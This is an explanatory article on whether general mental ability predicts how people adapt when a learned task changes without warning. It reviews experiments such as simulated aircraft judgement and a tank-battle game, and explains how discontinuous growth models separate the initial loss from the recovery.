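# Intelligence as a predictor of how well people, and AI systems, adapt when a task changes unexpectedly

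## General mental ability, adaptation and the task-change experiment

General mental ability (GMA) is what diverse cognitive tests measure in common. Psychologists estimate it by combining a person's scores on several such tests, and many call it general intelligence, or g. For about 25 years, work psychologists have run experiments on whether people with higher GMA cope better when a task they have already learned changes without warning. People with higher GMA usually perform better after the change, but in some experiments they also lose more of their earlier performance, so the answer depends on the measure. The same question now applies to AI systems, which people rank by test scores and then use in changing conditions.

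Such changes happen in real jobs. On 8 May 2024, a ransomware attack hit Ascension, a Catholic health system with 140 hospitals in the United States, and locked staff out of electronic records and the systems for ordering tests and drugs. Staff wrote orders by hand at the bedside, and other departments had to wait for the sheets to arrive (WRVO, 2024). A nurse with two decades in one of Ascension's neonatal intensive care units said he had found it hard to make out the correct dose on a medication record, a problem he had never had on the computer system (WUWF, 2024). The drugs and patients were much the same as the week before, but information now reached him in a new way.

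Intelligence might help a nurse in that position, but we can't tell from this case because the people involved differed in too many other ways. WRVO also spoke to a veteran nurse in Austin who remembered paper charts. A 2026 review of hospital cyberattacks, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, describes junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems and struggled with the switch to paper. So a nurse who manages well may learn quickly or may have used paper charts before. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving everyone the same unfamiliar task in a laboratory.

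### What cognitive tests have in common

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the scores rise together along an exact straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) correlated grades in several subjects with one another and with scores on a test of telling musical pitches apart. Every correlation was positive. In the table that Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann reproduce in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, the correlations range from 0.40, between music and pitch, to 0.83, between Classics and French. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.83 means that about 81 of every 100 people who are above average in Classics are also above average in French. At 0.40 the figure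 would be about 63, and at 0 it would be 50.

The pattern has held up well. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 pairwise correlations were positive. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) analyzed existing data from other researchers. Their university, UVU, reports that 96.9% of the data sets had a general factor.

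The general factor comes from factor analysis, a technique that accounts for many correlations with a few underlying quantities. In the simplest version, each test score is the sum of two parts, one that all the tests share and one specific to that test. A test's "g loading" is its correlation with the shared part. Spearman's loadings ran from 0.72 for music to 0.99 for Classics.

Researchers combine several tests because the total reflects general ability better than even a good single test does. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and one common factor is responsible for all of that correlation, then half the variation in any single test comes from the factor and half from whatever is peculiar to that test, including luck. When a person's scores on several such tests are added, the shared parts accumulate while the peculiar parts partly cancel. The factor then accounts for four fifths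 of the variation in a total of four tests, eight ninths in a total of eight, and *k*/(*k* + 1) in a total of *k*. A person who happens to have a large vocabulary, for example, gains much less from it in a total of eight tests than in a vocabulary test alone.

Theorists still disagree about what the factor is, and Warne and Burningham note that some equate it with general intelligence while others do not. Researchers have also long disagreed about the more specific abilities beneath it. The best-known division, which the psychologist Raymond Cattell published in 1943, is between fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is the capacity to see relations in any material, new or old. Crystallised ability is the stock of habits and knowledge that a person has built up in particular fields. An unexpected change in a task would seem to require fluid ability and make some crystallised ability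 less useful. A GMA score from a varied set of tests usually reflects both.

Some early definitions of intelligence come close to making intelligent people adaptable by definition. In 1914 the German psychologist William Stern defined intelligence as "a general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life", in the translation that Hambrick and colleagues quote. But intelligence tests do not pose the problem that the nurses faced. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of reasoning, the test-taker looks at a grid of figures with one missing, works out how the figures change along the rows and columns, and picks the one that completes the grid. Test-takers know that each item is a new puzzle, and they do not spend an hour getting good at one rule before it stops working. Experiments are needed to find out whether scores on such tests predict what people do when that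 happens.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. IQ scales usually set it at 15 points around an average of 100, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A standardised coefficient expresses a prediction in standard deviations. If GMA has a standardised coefficient of 0.3 as a predictor of performance, and two people are one standard deviation apart in GMA but alike on everything else in the model, the abler has a predicted score 0.3 standard deviations higher. When GMA is the only predictor, this coefficient equals the correlation. An effect of 0.3 is useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants but rather weak for predicting which of any two will perform better, since the abler of the pair would do so about 59 times in 100.

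### What counts as adapting at work

Chan (2000), in *Understanding Adaptation to Changes in the Work Environment*, defined individual adaptation as the process by which a person achieves some degree of fit between their behaviour and new demands at work. In this definition, the demands come from novel and often ill-defined problems in a changing and uncertain situation. Adaptive performance is the resulting change in what a person does to meet the demands of a new or altered situation at work.

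Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In *Professionals' adaptive expertise and adaptive performance in educational and workplace settings*, Pelgrim, Hissink and colleagues (2022) searched for existing reviews of the subject and kept nine. The reviews used "adaptability", "adaptivity", "adaptive skill", "adaptive expertise", "adaptive performance" and "performance adaptation" with no clear difference in meaning. Pelgrim, Hissink and colleagues concluded that adaptive performance is triggered by a change, which can range from new to the learner to new to the world. Laboratory experiments fall at the new-to-the-learner end of that range, because the experimenter already knows the new rules.

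The most influential attempt to say what adaptive performance consists of is by Elaine Pulakos and colleagues, in *Adaptability in the workplace* (2000). They started from 9,462 critical incidents, which are short accounts of something a worker did that was notably effective or ineffective, from 21 jobs. Only 1,311 of these, about one in seven, described adaptive behaviour. The researchers sorted those by content and arrived at eight kinds:

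- solving problems creatively
- dealing with uncertain or unpredictable work situations
- learning new tasks, technologies and procedures
- adapting to other people
- adapting to other cultures
- adapting to physical conditions
- handling work stress
- handling emergencies or crises

They then turned the list into a questionnaire, the Job Adaptability Inventory, and gave it to people in 24 other jobs. Answers from 1,619 respondents grouped into the same eight kinds, and the eight-part model also fitted the answers from the other 1,715.

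Two of the eight, dealing with unpredictable situations and learning new tasks and procedures, correspond closely to an unexpected change of task. The Ascension nurses had to do both while also handling a crisis and considerable stress. An experiment that changes the rules of a computer simulation measures little or nothing of the other six, so a person who does well in it may still adapt poorly to a new team or a foreign office.

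Later researchers have proposed shorter lists. *Focus on Opportunities and Adaptive Performance* (Stasielowicz, 2024) uses a questionnaire that reduces the eight kinds of adaptation to two, social and task-oriented, and leaves out the physical kind. Two categories fit the data behind the questionnaire better than a larger number did. Under this scheme, the experiments are almost entirely about task-oriented adaptation.

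How researchers measure adaptation matters as much as how they divide it up. Subjective measures are ratings by the person, colleagues or a supervisor, while objective measures are scores on a task that changes. The two can produce different results for the same people. Stasielowicz had 258 participants rate their own adaptability and do a stock-pricing task that changed partway through. After adjustment for education, those who saw more opportunities in their working future rated themselves as more adaptable, but there was no substantial evidence that they adapted better on the task. Optimistic people may just rate their own coping more favourably. Scoring behaviour in an experiment avoids this problem, but it captures only the kinds of adaptation that one task can measure.

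### The task-change experiment

In a task-change experiment, participants usually take cognitive tests, from which the researchers compute a GMA score. They then learn a task, typically on a computer, and practise it over several rounds while the program records their accuracy or speed. Stasielowicz lists radar-tracking simulations, video games and making presentation slides among the tasks used. At a point set in advance, the researchers change the task without telling participants. For example, a cue that used to matter stops mattering, or the scoring follows a different rule. Participants carry on, and the researchers compare their performance before and after the change with their GMA scores.

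The task is harder because participants aren't told that it has changed. Hambrick and colleagues mention the American who drives in Britain and has to override the habit of keeping to the right. That driver knows the new rule but may find it hard to follow. Participants in a task-change experiment also have to override a habit, but first they must notice that it no longer works and then find out what would. In the process model that Stasielowicz draws on, a person detects or anticipates the change, identifies what it demands, chooses a strategy, tries it, and revises it based on the results. Someone can go wrong at any of these steps, and researchers can't tell which one from a low score alone.

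In some experiments with an "unannounced" change, participants have no idea that a change will come, while in others they know one will come but not what it will be or when. Forewarned participants can keep some of their attention free, avoid settling too deeply into a routine, and interpret a sudden run of bad scores as the change they were expecting. Those without warning may blame the bad scores on carelessness or bad luck and keep doing what used to work. A hospital that has rehearsed for computer failures is like the forewarned participants. Ascension's hospital in Austin was not prepared, according to the veteran nurse's account to WRVO. High GMA could plausibly help people notice a change, work out a response, or both, so there is no reason to expect the same results from both kinds of experiment.

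A larger ambiguity runs through the whole subject. The claim that GMA "predicts adaptation" can mean that abler people perform at a higher level after the change, that they lose less when it happens, or that they recover faster. These are separate facts, and they can point in opposite directions. Here are invented scores, out of 100, for two people on the same task:

| | Higher GMA | Lower GMA |
|---|---|---|
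| Last score before the change | 80 | 60 |
| First score after the change | 60 | 50 |
| Score five rounds later | 75 | 60 |
| Immediate loss | 20 | 10 |
| Gain per round after the change | 3 | 2 |

The more able person scores higher at every point, including after the change. That person also lost twice as much when the task changed, and then improved faster. "Recovery" is ambiguous too, because after five rounds the slower learner is back at their old score and the faster one is still five points short of theirs. A researcher could use these figures to report, without any arithmetical mistake, either that intelligence helps adaptation or that it hinders it.

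The post-change level is the easiest of the three to measure but the hardest to interpret, because abler people tend to do better at complex tasks whether or not anything unexpected happens. They do somewhat better in ordinary jobs, and Hambrick and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 47 studies that found a correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and complex problem-solving, much of it in computer simulations. Part of that advantage will carry over when a task changes. Suppose GMA correlates at 0.4 with performance before a change, performance before correlates at 0.7 with performance after, and GMA has no other influence on performance after the change. GMA will still correlate with performance after the change, at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A researcher who looked only at the later scores would find that intelligence "predicts adaptation" even though it contributed nothing to adapting.

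To measure loss and recovery, researchers need repeated scores from each person before and after the change, and they need to separate both quantities from the person's starting level and earlier rate of learning. The early experiments mostly compared levels of performance. Such comparisons can still be informative if the link with GMA grows stronger after the change, because carry-over alone should weaken it. Jeffrey LePine, Jason Colquitt and Amir Erez reported this pattern in *Adaptability to changing task contexts* (2000), a decision-making experiment in which the rules changed without warning.

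## The first experiments: decision rules that change without warning

### Judging aircraft by changing rules

In the experiment reported in *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, 73 undergraduates each spent three hours running a simulated naval air defence on a computer. They judged how to respond to 75 aircraft, one after another, using nine cues, and got feedback after every decision. Some cues counted more than others towards the correct answer. Without telling the participants, the researchers changed how much the cues counted after the 25th aircraft and again after the 50th.

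Suppose an aircraft's speed used to count heavily but now counts for little. A participant who still treats fast aircraft as dangerous will start making larger errors, but not every time, because some fast aircraft are dangerous for other reasons. The feedback gives the size of an error but not its cause, so the change is easy to miss.

The researchers wanted to know whether GMA and two personality traits, openness to experience and conscientiousness, predict decisions better after such a change than before it. Psychologists measure both traits by questionnaire. Openness to experience covers imagination, curiosity and broad-mindedness. Conscientiousness covers dependability (being careful, orderly and dutiful) and volition (the drive to work hard and achieve).

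To test whether a predictor's effect has changed, researchers multiply the predictor by an indicator of whether a decision came before or after the change. For GMA, the simplest version of the model is:

*accuracy* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *GMA* + *b*₂ × *After* + *b*₃ × (*GMA* × *After*)

Here *After* is 0 for decisions before the change and 1 for decisions after it. Before the change the last two terms are zero, so two people one unit apart in GMA differ by *b*₁ in predicted accuracy. After the change they differ by *b*₁ + *b*₃. For example, if *b*₁ is 0.20 and *b*₃ is 0.15, the advantage of the person with higher GMA grows from 0.20 to 0.35. The researcher then checks whether *b*₃ is further from zero than chance would easily explain.

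A positive *b*₃ shows only that the gap between more able and less able people widened. More able people may have lost less or recovered faster, but the gap may also have widened even if the task had not changed.

Before the rules changed, GMA was the only one of the three characteristics that predicted how well people made decisions, and people with higher GMA made better ones. After the change, GMA had a larger effect, and both personality traits also predicted performance. People high in openness made better decisions, as the researchers had expected, but conscientious people unexpectedly made worse ones. The harm came from order, dutifulness and deliberation, the parts of conscientiousness that make up dependability, and not from competence, achievement striving and self-discipline, which make up volition.

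*An Integrative Model of Team Adaptation* (LePine, 1998), a doctoral dissertation on the same kind of task, gives the reasons for expecting a different result. Someone whose results fall short of a goal can change what they do, or they can lower the goal, dismiss the feedback or give up. LePine argued that conscientious people stay committed to their goals and should therefore change what they do. He expected the same of open people, because they tend to treat an error as a chance to learn and are more willing to leave a routine. The argument about conscientiousness seems to have overlooked that a dutiful, orderly person may also be committed to the procedure, and so make mistakes by following it after it has stopped working. That explanation fits the split between dependability and volition, but the researchers looked for the split only after seeing the surprising result, so it needed a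 new test.

The sample was also small, with only 73 participants. Each made 75 decisions, enough to measure that person fairly well, but when comparing 73 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.50. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

### Learning that can pass for adaptation

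A more serious problem is that average performance rose after the rules changed. If a change disrupts what people have learned, their performance should fall, at least for a while. A rise suggests that participants were still learning the task when the change came, and that they gained more from practice than they lost from the change. Performance could still have fallen briefly, since an average over 25 decisions would hide a few bad ones at the start.

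Continued learning matters because abler people usually learn complex tasks faster. Here are invented scores for two people who practise a task whose rules never change. They start level at 50, and the abler one gains 6 points in each block of 25 problems while the other gains 4:

| | Problems 1–25 | Problems 26–50 | Problems 51–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher GMA | 56 | 62 | 68 |
| Average GMA | 54 | 58 | 62 |
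| Gap | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The gap is 2 points in the first block and averages 5 points in the other two. A researcher who fitted the model to these scores, with *After* set to 1 from problem 26 onwards, would find a positive *b*₃. The researcher could then conclude that GMA matters more once people have to adapt, even though neither person adapted to anything.

As argued earlier, carry-over alone should weaken the link with GMA, but only if abler people's advantage is fixed at the moment of the change. If they are still learning faster, their advantage grows by itself. *Adaptability to changing task contexts* did not control for how fast each person had been learning, so it cannot separate the two possibilities.

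The personality results are open to the same objection in principle. Open people may have learned faster throughout, and dependable people more slowly, with the differences taking 25 problems to become visible. The experiment does not settle whether this happened, but it seems less plausible for dependability than for GMA. There is no obvious reason why careful people would be slow to learn a stable set of rules, and it is easier to see why they would be slow to abandon one.

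A comparison group that judged all 75 aircraft under the same rules would show how far the gap widens through practice alone. Researchers can also use the discontinuous growth model, which estimates each person's rate of learning before the change and tests whether performance afterwards departs from it. Learning is still part of adapting, because people have to learn the new rules, and abler people may well learn them faster. But a wider gap after the change is not evidence of this unless researchers know how fast the gap was widening before.

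A later study of individuals, Rayne's *Individual Adaptation* (2010), offers only limited evidence. It trained 69 college students on a different computer simulation and varied the workload. More able students performed better at the different workloads. The effect of ability depended on how conscientious the student was, and the predicted effect of openness did not appear. A heavier workload is a milder test than a change of rules, because students could do well by applying the method they had learned faster, without noticing or unlearning anything. The missing effect of openness is also weak evidence against the earlier result, because with 69 students a true correlation of 0.2 would reach the usual standard of statistical significance less than half the time.

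### Teams that lose a line of communication

LePine then studied teams, using a version of the aircraft task in which three people at networked computers share the work. The players, called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, each know how to interpret three of the nine cues. Alpha deals with location, Bravo with movement and Charlie with the type of aircraft. Each lacks one of the cues they need and has to get it from a teammate. Bravo and Charlie send recommendations to Alpha, who makes the final decision on a seven-point scale from "ignore" to "defend".

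Partway through, a link fails and Bravo can no longer send Charlie one cue, the aircraft's rate of climb or descent. Charlie cannot make a sound recommendation without it. Bravo can still select the command to send the cue, but Charlie receives nothing. The two cannot exchange text messages either. The efficient workaround is for Bravo to send the figure to Alpha, who types it in a message to Charlie.

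Here the rules for judging aircraft stay the same and only the route of the information changes. This is closer to what happened to the nurses at Ascension than an unannounced change in the weight of a cue is. The solution also requires all three people. Charlie has to tell someone that the figure is missing, and Alpha has to take on an extra job.

Teams often failed to find the workaround. In a pilot study for the dissertation, LePine taught it to five teams in advance and left 15 to discover it. Over the first 11 aircraft after the failure, the prepared teams missed the correct answer by 0.69 points on average and the others by 2.00. Three of the 15 never got the figure to Charlie. One team found a way after three aircraft but chatted so much that its decisions were among the least accurate. In the main experiment, 75 of the 141 teams eventually settled into a new routine that kept Charlie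 informed.

LePine warned participants in the dissertation experiment that some communications might be jammed and told them to do their best to work around any jamming, so that they would not mistake the failure for a broken computer and stop. They did not know which link would fail or when.

LePine (2003), in *Team adaptation and postchange performance*, studied 73 teams for whom the link failed abruptly. Teams whose members had higher GMA performed better after the failure, but GMA did not explain differences in performance before it. The advantage was mediated by how effectively teams reorganised their roles. Teams with higher GMA reorganised better, and teams that reorganised better made more accurate decisions. Openness helped after the change and dependability hurt, as in the result for individuals, which makes the dependability finding less likely to be a fluke. Achievement striving,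 the other half of conscientiousness, helped. These opposite effects may be why the dissertation found no overall effect of conscientiousness on whether teams adapted.

*Adaptation of Teams in Response to Unforeseen Change* (LePine, 2005) provided more detailed evidence on ability, using 64 teams for whom the link failed gradually. It began to drop out at the 44th aircraft, failed increasingly often, and did not work at all from the 64th aircraft onwards. The study was mainly about how goals affect teams, but members also took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 50-question test of GMA, and LePine averaged the three scores in each team.

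For each of the last 20 aircraft, LePine recorded whether Alpha had sent Charlie the missing figure. This measures what the team did to adapt, rather than how well it judged aircraft. Members' average ability correlated at 0.42 with the number of aircraft for which the team used this workaround. The team's accuracy before the failure correlated with that number at only 0.14, which could be due to chance. Carry-over from earlier skill can therefore hardly explain the link between ability and adapting, so this is stronger evidence than a widening gap in scores.

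Abler teams gained their advantage before the link failed completely. By the time it did, each extra point in a team's average test score multiplied the odds of having a workaround in place by about 1.24. LePine put the probability at 30% for teams one standard deviation above average in ability and 21% for teams one standard deviation below, but the coefficient and standard deviation in the same article imply about 38% and 18%. Among teams that still had no workaround, abler teams were no quicker than others to adopt one. Ability seems to have helped while the link was still working some of the time and nobody could be sure that the problem would last. The effect of ability did not differ reliably between teams with hard goals and teams with easy ones.

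How abler teams managed this is less clear. Two doctoral students rated the messages that team members had exchanged. Teams that spent more of the failing period analysing the problem and suggesting alternatives were more likely to have adapted by the end of it, but abler teams did no more of this than others (the standardised coefficient for ability was −0.02). Abler teams may have needed less discussion to reach the same point, or made better suggestions, which ratings of how much a team analysed and planned would not capture well. A more accurate picture of the links may also have helped. In the dissertation, LePine reports asking participants after the experiment how reliable each link had been at different stages. Abler individuals answered more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.11.

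The objection about learning is weaker for the 2005 article. Average accuracy fell after the failure, from 6.18 to 5.25 on a scale where higher is better, so this change did disrupt performance. The pilot study also suggests that teams had settled into their routine before the failure. The average time for members to receive the information they needed fell from 22 seconds in the first ten aircraft after training to 17 in the next ten, and then barely changed. Accuracy may have kept improving after speed levelled off, so the objection still applies to some extent.

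Ability correlated at 0.24 with accuracy before the link began to fail and at 0.36 afterwards. With only 64 teams, chance could easily produce that difference. But accuracy varied twice as much between teams after the failure, so a similar correlation meant a larger gap in points. Teams one standard deviation apart in ability differed by about 0.13 points before the failure and 0.38 points after. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.26 between ability and the change in a team's accuracy, so teams with abler members tended to lose less accuracy. The later score is an average over 20 aircraft, so it combines a team's initial loss with any recovery that followed.

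A correlation of 0.24 before the failure also casts some doubt on the 2003 finding that ability mattered only afterwards, because a true correlation of about that size would often not be statistically significant in a sample of 73 teams. It is safer to conclude from the two articles that ability mattered more after the failure than before it.

The dissertation and the two articles may well report on largely the same teams, so they should not count as three separate confirmations. All three use the same task, the same failed link and the same ability test. The dissertation had 141 teams, some with an abrupt failure and some with a gradual one. The 2003 article had 73 teams with an abrupt failure and the 2005 article had 64 with a gradual one, for a total of 137.

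## Separating the initial loss from the recovery

In *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, the lead of more able people grew after the rules changed, but practice alone might have widened it. Jonas Lang, a psychologist at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, addressed this problem in his doctoral dissertation (2007). He used a model that accounts for how fast people were learning before the change and separately estimates how much performance they lost and how fast they recovered. *General Mental Ability and Two Types of Adaptation to Unforeseen Change* (Lang and Bliese, 2009) is the published version. People with higher general mental ability lost more performance when the task changed, and there was no evidence that they recovered at a different rate.

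### The tank-battle experiment

Lang gave three ability tests to 184 German students and school pupils and combined the results into a GMA score. The participants then played six trials of a tank-battle computer game. They fought one opponent in the first three trials. Then, without warning, the game moved to a new map with three opponents.

Participants in the aircraft experiment had to notice that a cue had stopped mattering. In the tank game, the change was obvious, but players had to work out how to fight three tanks on unfamiliar ground. Bliese (2022), in *Multilevel Modeling in R (2.7)*, describes the new version as substantially more difficult, so part of any drop in score would have occurred even if a player had adapted perfectly.

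Some of the scores are public. They divide the game into twelve periods, with the change after the sixth, according to R Documentation's *Tank data from Bliese and Lang (2016)*. Here are the first two players in the data:

| | Six periods before the change | Six periods after it |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −5, 0, −3, −9, −7, −3 | −7, −3, −11, −5, −1, −4 |
| Player 2 | 3, 17, 18, 10, 22, 14 | −3, 6, 10, 15, 14, 7 |

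Player 2 learned the game quickly, dropped 17 points when it changed, and was back at 15 by the fourth period on the new map. Player 1 never learned the game well, so had few points to lose. The public data include each player's conscientiousness but not their general mental ability (GMA), so we can't tell which player had the higher GMA.

Scores also vary for no obvious reason. Player 2's score dropped 8 points between the third and fourth periods, when nothing had changed. Comparing one score from before the change with one from after is therefore a poor way to measure how much the change lowered a person's score. Using all of that person's scores is better.

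The dissertation has six trials and the public data have twelve periods, but each trial is almost certainly the sum of two periods. Bliese fitted a growth model to the public data, and its predicted scores, added in pairs, average 1.70 before the change and 7.41 after it. The dissertation's coefficients give 1.70 and 7.42. The dissertation and the 2009 article therefore count as one piece of evidence.

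### The discontinuous growth model

An ordinary growth model draws a line through a person's scores over time. A discontinuous growth model lets the line jump at a known moment and continue at a new slope. Lang's version is:

*Y* = π₀ + π₁ × *SA* + π₂ × *TA* + π₃ × *RA* + *error*

*Y* is a person's score on one trial. *SA* (skill acquisition), *TA* (transition adaptation) and *RA* (reacquisition adaptation) are counters, and the researcher fixes their values in advance:

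| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SA* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| *TA* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *RA* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

On trial 1 all three counters are zero, so π₀ is the person's starting level, or basal performance. Each further trial adds π₁, the rate of improvement before the change. From trial 4, the first on the new map, the model also adds π₂, which is usually negative because performance tends to drop when the map changes. From trial 5 it also adds π₃ for each trial after trial 4.

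*SA* keeps increasing after the change, so the model extends the old learning line to trial 4 as if the game had stayed the same. π₂ is the distance between that line and the person's actual level, not the fall from the last score before the change.

The drop in scores from one trial to the next can differ a lot from the transition effect, which is measured against the earlier trend. For a participant of average GMA, Lang estimated a starting level of −4.68, an improvement of 6.38 points per trial, a transition effect of −8.93 and a reacquisition effect of −4.49. The predicted scores for the first three trials are −4.7, 1.7 and 8.1. If the trend had continued, the fourth would have been 14.5, and subtracting the transition effect gives 5.5. The predicted score on trial 4 is therefore only 2.6 points lower than on trial 3, but 8.9 points below the earlier trend.

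The reacquisition effect of −4.49 is also a change relative to the earlier rate of improvement, which was 6.38 points per trial. People still improved with practice on the new map, but more slowly, by 6.38 − 4.49 = 1.89 points per trial.

Comparing scores with participants' earlier trend solves a problem with the aircraft experiment, where average performance rose after the rules changed, making it hard to say whether the change had disrupted anything. Average scores rose in the tank game too, from 1.7 over the first three trials to 7.4 over the last three. But participants had been improving so fast that this rise still left them far below their earlier trend.

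To bring in GMA, the model lets each of the four quantities depend on it. For the transition effect of person *i*, the equation is:

π₂ᵢ = β₂₀ + β₂₁ × *GMA*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ

If GMA is measured in standard deviations from the average, β₂₀ is the transition effect for a person of average ability, and β₂₁ is how much that effect changes with each standard deviation of GMA. The last term, *u*ᵢ, is the difference between this person's transition effect and the average for people of the same ability. π₀, π₁ and π₃ have similar equations.

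The researcher estimates all of these equations together from everyone's scores. Fitting a separate line to each person and then correlating the slopes with GMA would be simpler but unreliable, because each person has only three scores on either side of the change. Treating the 1,104 scores as if they came from 1,104 people would be worse. Scores from the same player resemble one another, so they provide less independent information than scores from different people would, and the results would look more certain than they are.

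Biesanz, Deeb-Sossa and colleagues (2004) explain in *The Role of Coding Time in Estimating and Interpreting Growth Curve Models* that the numbers a researcher assigns to time determine what the estimates mean. If Lang had counted *RA* as 1, 2, 3 on the last three trials instead of 0, 1, 2, the average transition effect would have been −4.44 instead of −8.93, even though the participants' performance and the predicted scores would have been the same.

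Many researchers now use the model. Stasielowicz applied it to the stock-pricing task with eight measurement occasions, and *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task* uses it to study repeated changes. Studies that use the model can be compared only if their counters measure the same thing.

### How much the abler players lost

GMA was related to the four quantities as follows:

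| | Average participant | Difference for each standard deviation of GMA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | −4.68 | +5.61 |
| Improvement per trial before the change | 6.38 | +0.80 |
| Transition adaptation | −8.93 | −4.06 |
| Reacquisition adaptation | −4.49 | −0.54 |

Players with higher GMA started well ahead and improved slightly faster. When the map changed, players fell a further 4.06 points below their earlier trend for each additional standard deviation of GMA. Lang reported a *p*-value of .006 for this effect, which means that if GMA had no relation to transition adaptation, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur in about 6 of every 1,000 such experiments. The corresponding 95% confidence interval runs from about −7.0 to −1.2. The experiment is good evidence that the effect was negative, but its true size could be less than a third of the estimate. The difference in reacquisition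 was small enough to be due to chance.

The table converts these coefficients into predicted scores for two players, one a standard deviation above average in GMA and the other a standard deviation below. For the abler player, the starting level is −4.68 + 5.61 = 0.93, and the rate of improvement is 6.38 + 0.80 = 7.18 points per trial. Three steps of 7.18 raise the predicted score to 22.47 at trial 4. The transition effect is −8.93 − 4.06 = −12.99, which lowers the prediction to 9.48. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table. All of these scores are calculated from Lang's coefficients and are not observed averages.

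| Trial | Higher GMA | Lower GMA | Lead of the abler player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −10.3 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 | −4.7 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 4 (new map) | 9.5 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 |

The player with higher GMA drops by almost 6 points on the new map, while the other player's score rises slightly. The lead shrinks by nearly half but never disappears, so someone picking a player for the new map by GMA alone should still have picked the one with higher GMA.

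By 2012, several groups of experimenters had concluded that people of lower ability can perform better than people of higher ability in some conditions, including unpredictable change. Beier and Oswald (2012) re-examined that research in *Is cognitive ability a liability?* and argued that it fits the older view that ability helps. The tank game does not support the claim that less able people perform better, because the less able player in the table has a smaller loss but a lower score on every trial.

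### Measuring the loss from the last score instead

*Understanding Relative and Absolute Change in Discontinuous Growth Models* (Bliese and Lang, 2016) describes an alternative to measuring from the extended learning line. *SA* stops increasing when the change comes, so over six trials it is coded 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2. The transition effect is then the drop from the person's level on the last trial before the change, and the reacquisition effect is the person's actual rate of improvement afterwards. Bliese and Lang call these absolute changes, as opposed to relative changes, which are measured against the old trend.

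Bliese worked through both codings on the public tank data. Over the six periods before the change, scores rose by an average of 1.81 points per period. Relative to that trend, the transition effect was −4.98 and the slope afterwards was lower by 1.22. In absolute terms, scores fell by 3.17 when the map changed and then rose by 0.59 per period. The slope term is negative in the relative coding and positive in the absolute coding because players were still improving after the change, but more slowly than before.

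The two codings are the same model with its parameters rearranged. Lecture slides from CILVR (2010), a statistics centre at the University of Maryland, point out that this kind of rearrangement doesn't change how well a model fits the data. Researchers therefore can't use the data to decide which coding is right, and the choice depends on what they want to know.

In the dissertation, each standard deviation of GMA added 0.80 points per trial to the old learning line. The GMA effect on transition, −4.06, compares performance after the change with that line extended by one trial, which raises the expected score more for abler players. Without the extra trial, the effect is −4.06 + 0.80 = −3.26. About a fifth of the original effect therefore came from points that abler players were expected to gain on trial 4 and didn't, and the rest came from losing points they already had.

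| | Higher GMA | Lower GMA |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from the earlier trend on trial 4 | 13.0 | 4.9 |
| Change in score from trial 3 to trial 4 | −5.8 | +0.7 |
| Slowdown in improvement, points per trial | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Improvement after the change, points per trial | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The two codings give results in the same direction for the initial loss but in opposite directions for recovery. The more able player's learning slowed down more, but that player still improved faster on the new map. Neither difference is large enough to mean much in this experiment.

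The absolute fall is the better measure for people who have to cope with a change. If a hospital's computers fail, its managers need to know how much less work their staff will get through tomorrow than today. The relative measure is better for other purposes, such as working out how far a new computer system set back a team that was still getting faster on the old one. It requires a guess about what would have happened without the change, and the guess becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. By trial 6, Lang's projected line for the average participant reaches 27.2, and nobody knows whether an average player could have scored that high.

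### Four answers from one experiment

Lang also analysed the tank data in the ways that earlier researchers had used, and the answer depended on the method:

| Question | Result for GMA |
|---|---|
| Did abler people perform better after the change? | β = .32 |
| Did they perform better than others who had done equally well before it? | β = .01 |
| Did their scores rise or fall more than other people's? | *r* = −.10 |
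| Did they fall further below their own earlier trend? | Yes, by 4.06 points per standard deviation |

General mental ability (GMA) predicts adaptive performance with a standardised coefficient (β) of .32, but part of that link comes from the lead that players with higher GMA already had on the old map.

The usual remedy is to control for performance before the change, and when Lang did this, the effect of general mental ability (GMA) disappeared. Among people with the same average score before the change, those with higher GMA did no better after it. On this evidence, GMA neither helps nor hurts adaptation.

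The change score is later performance minus earlier performance. Its correlation with GMA was slightly negative but not statistically significant. With 184 people, a correlation has to be at least about .145 in either direction to meet the usual threshold. A researcher relying only on change scores would have reported no clear effect.

Controlling for earlier performance and subtracting it give different results. Subtracting assumes that a player who was ahead before the change should keep the whole lead, whereas controlling estimates from the data how much of a lead people normally keep. Suppose players in general keep 60% of their lead over the average when the map changes, and a more able player goes from 10 points ahead to 6. Subtracting counts this as a loss of 4 points, but controlling for earlier performance counts it as no loss, because 6 points is the expected lead for a player who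 started 10 points ahead.

According to Lang's coefficients, a player one standard deviation above average in GMA was 6.4 points ahead of the average player over the first three trials and 4.2 points ahead over the last three, so abler players kept about two thirds of their lead. The null result (.01) suggests that less able people who were just as good at the game kept about as much of their lead. If so, good players lost the most, and abler people lost more than others because more of them were good players.

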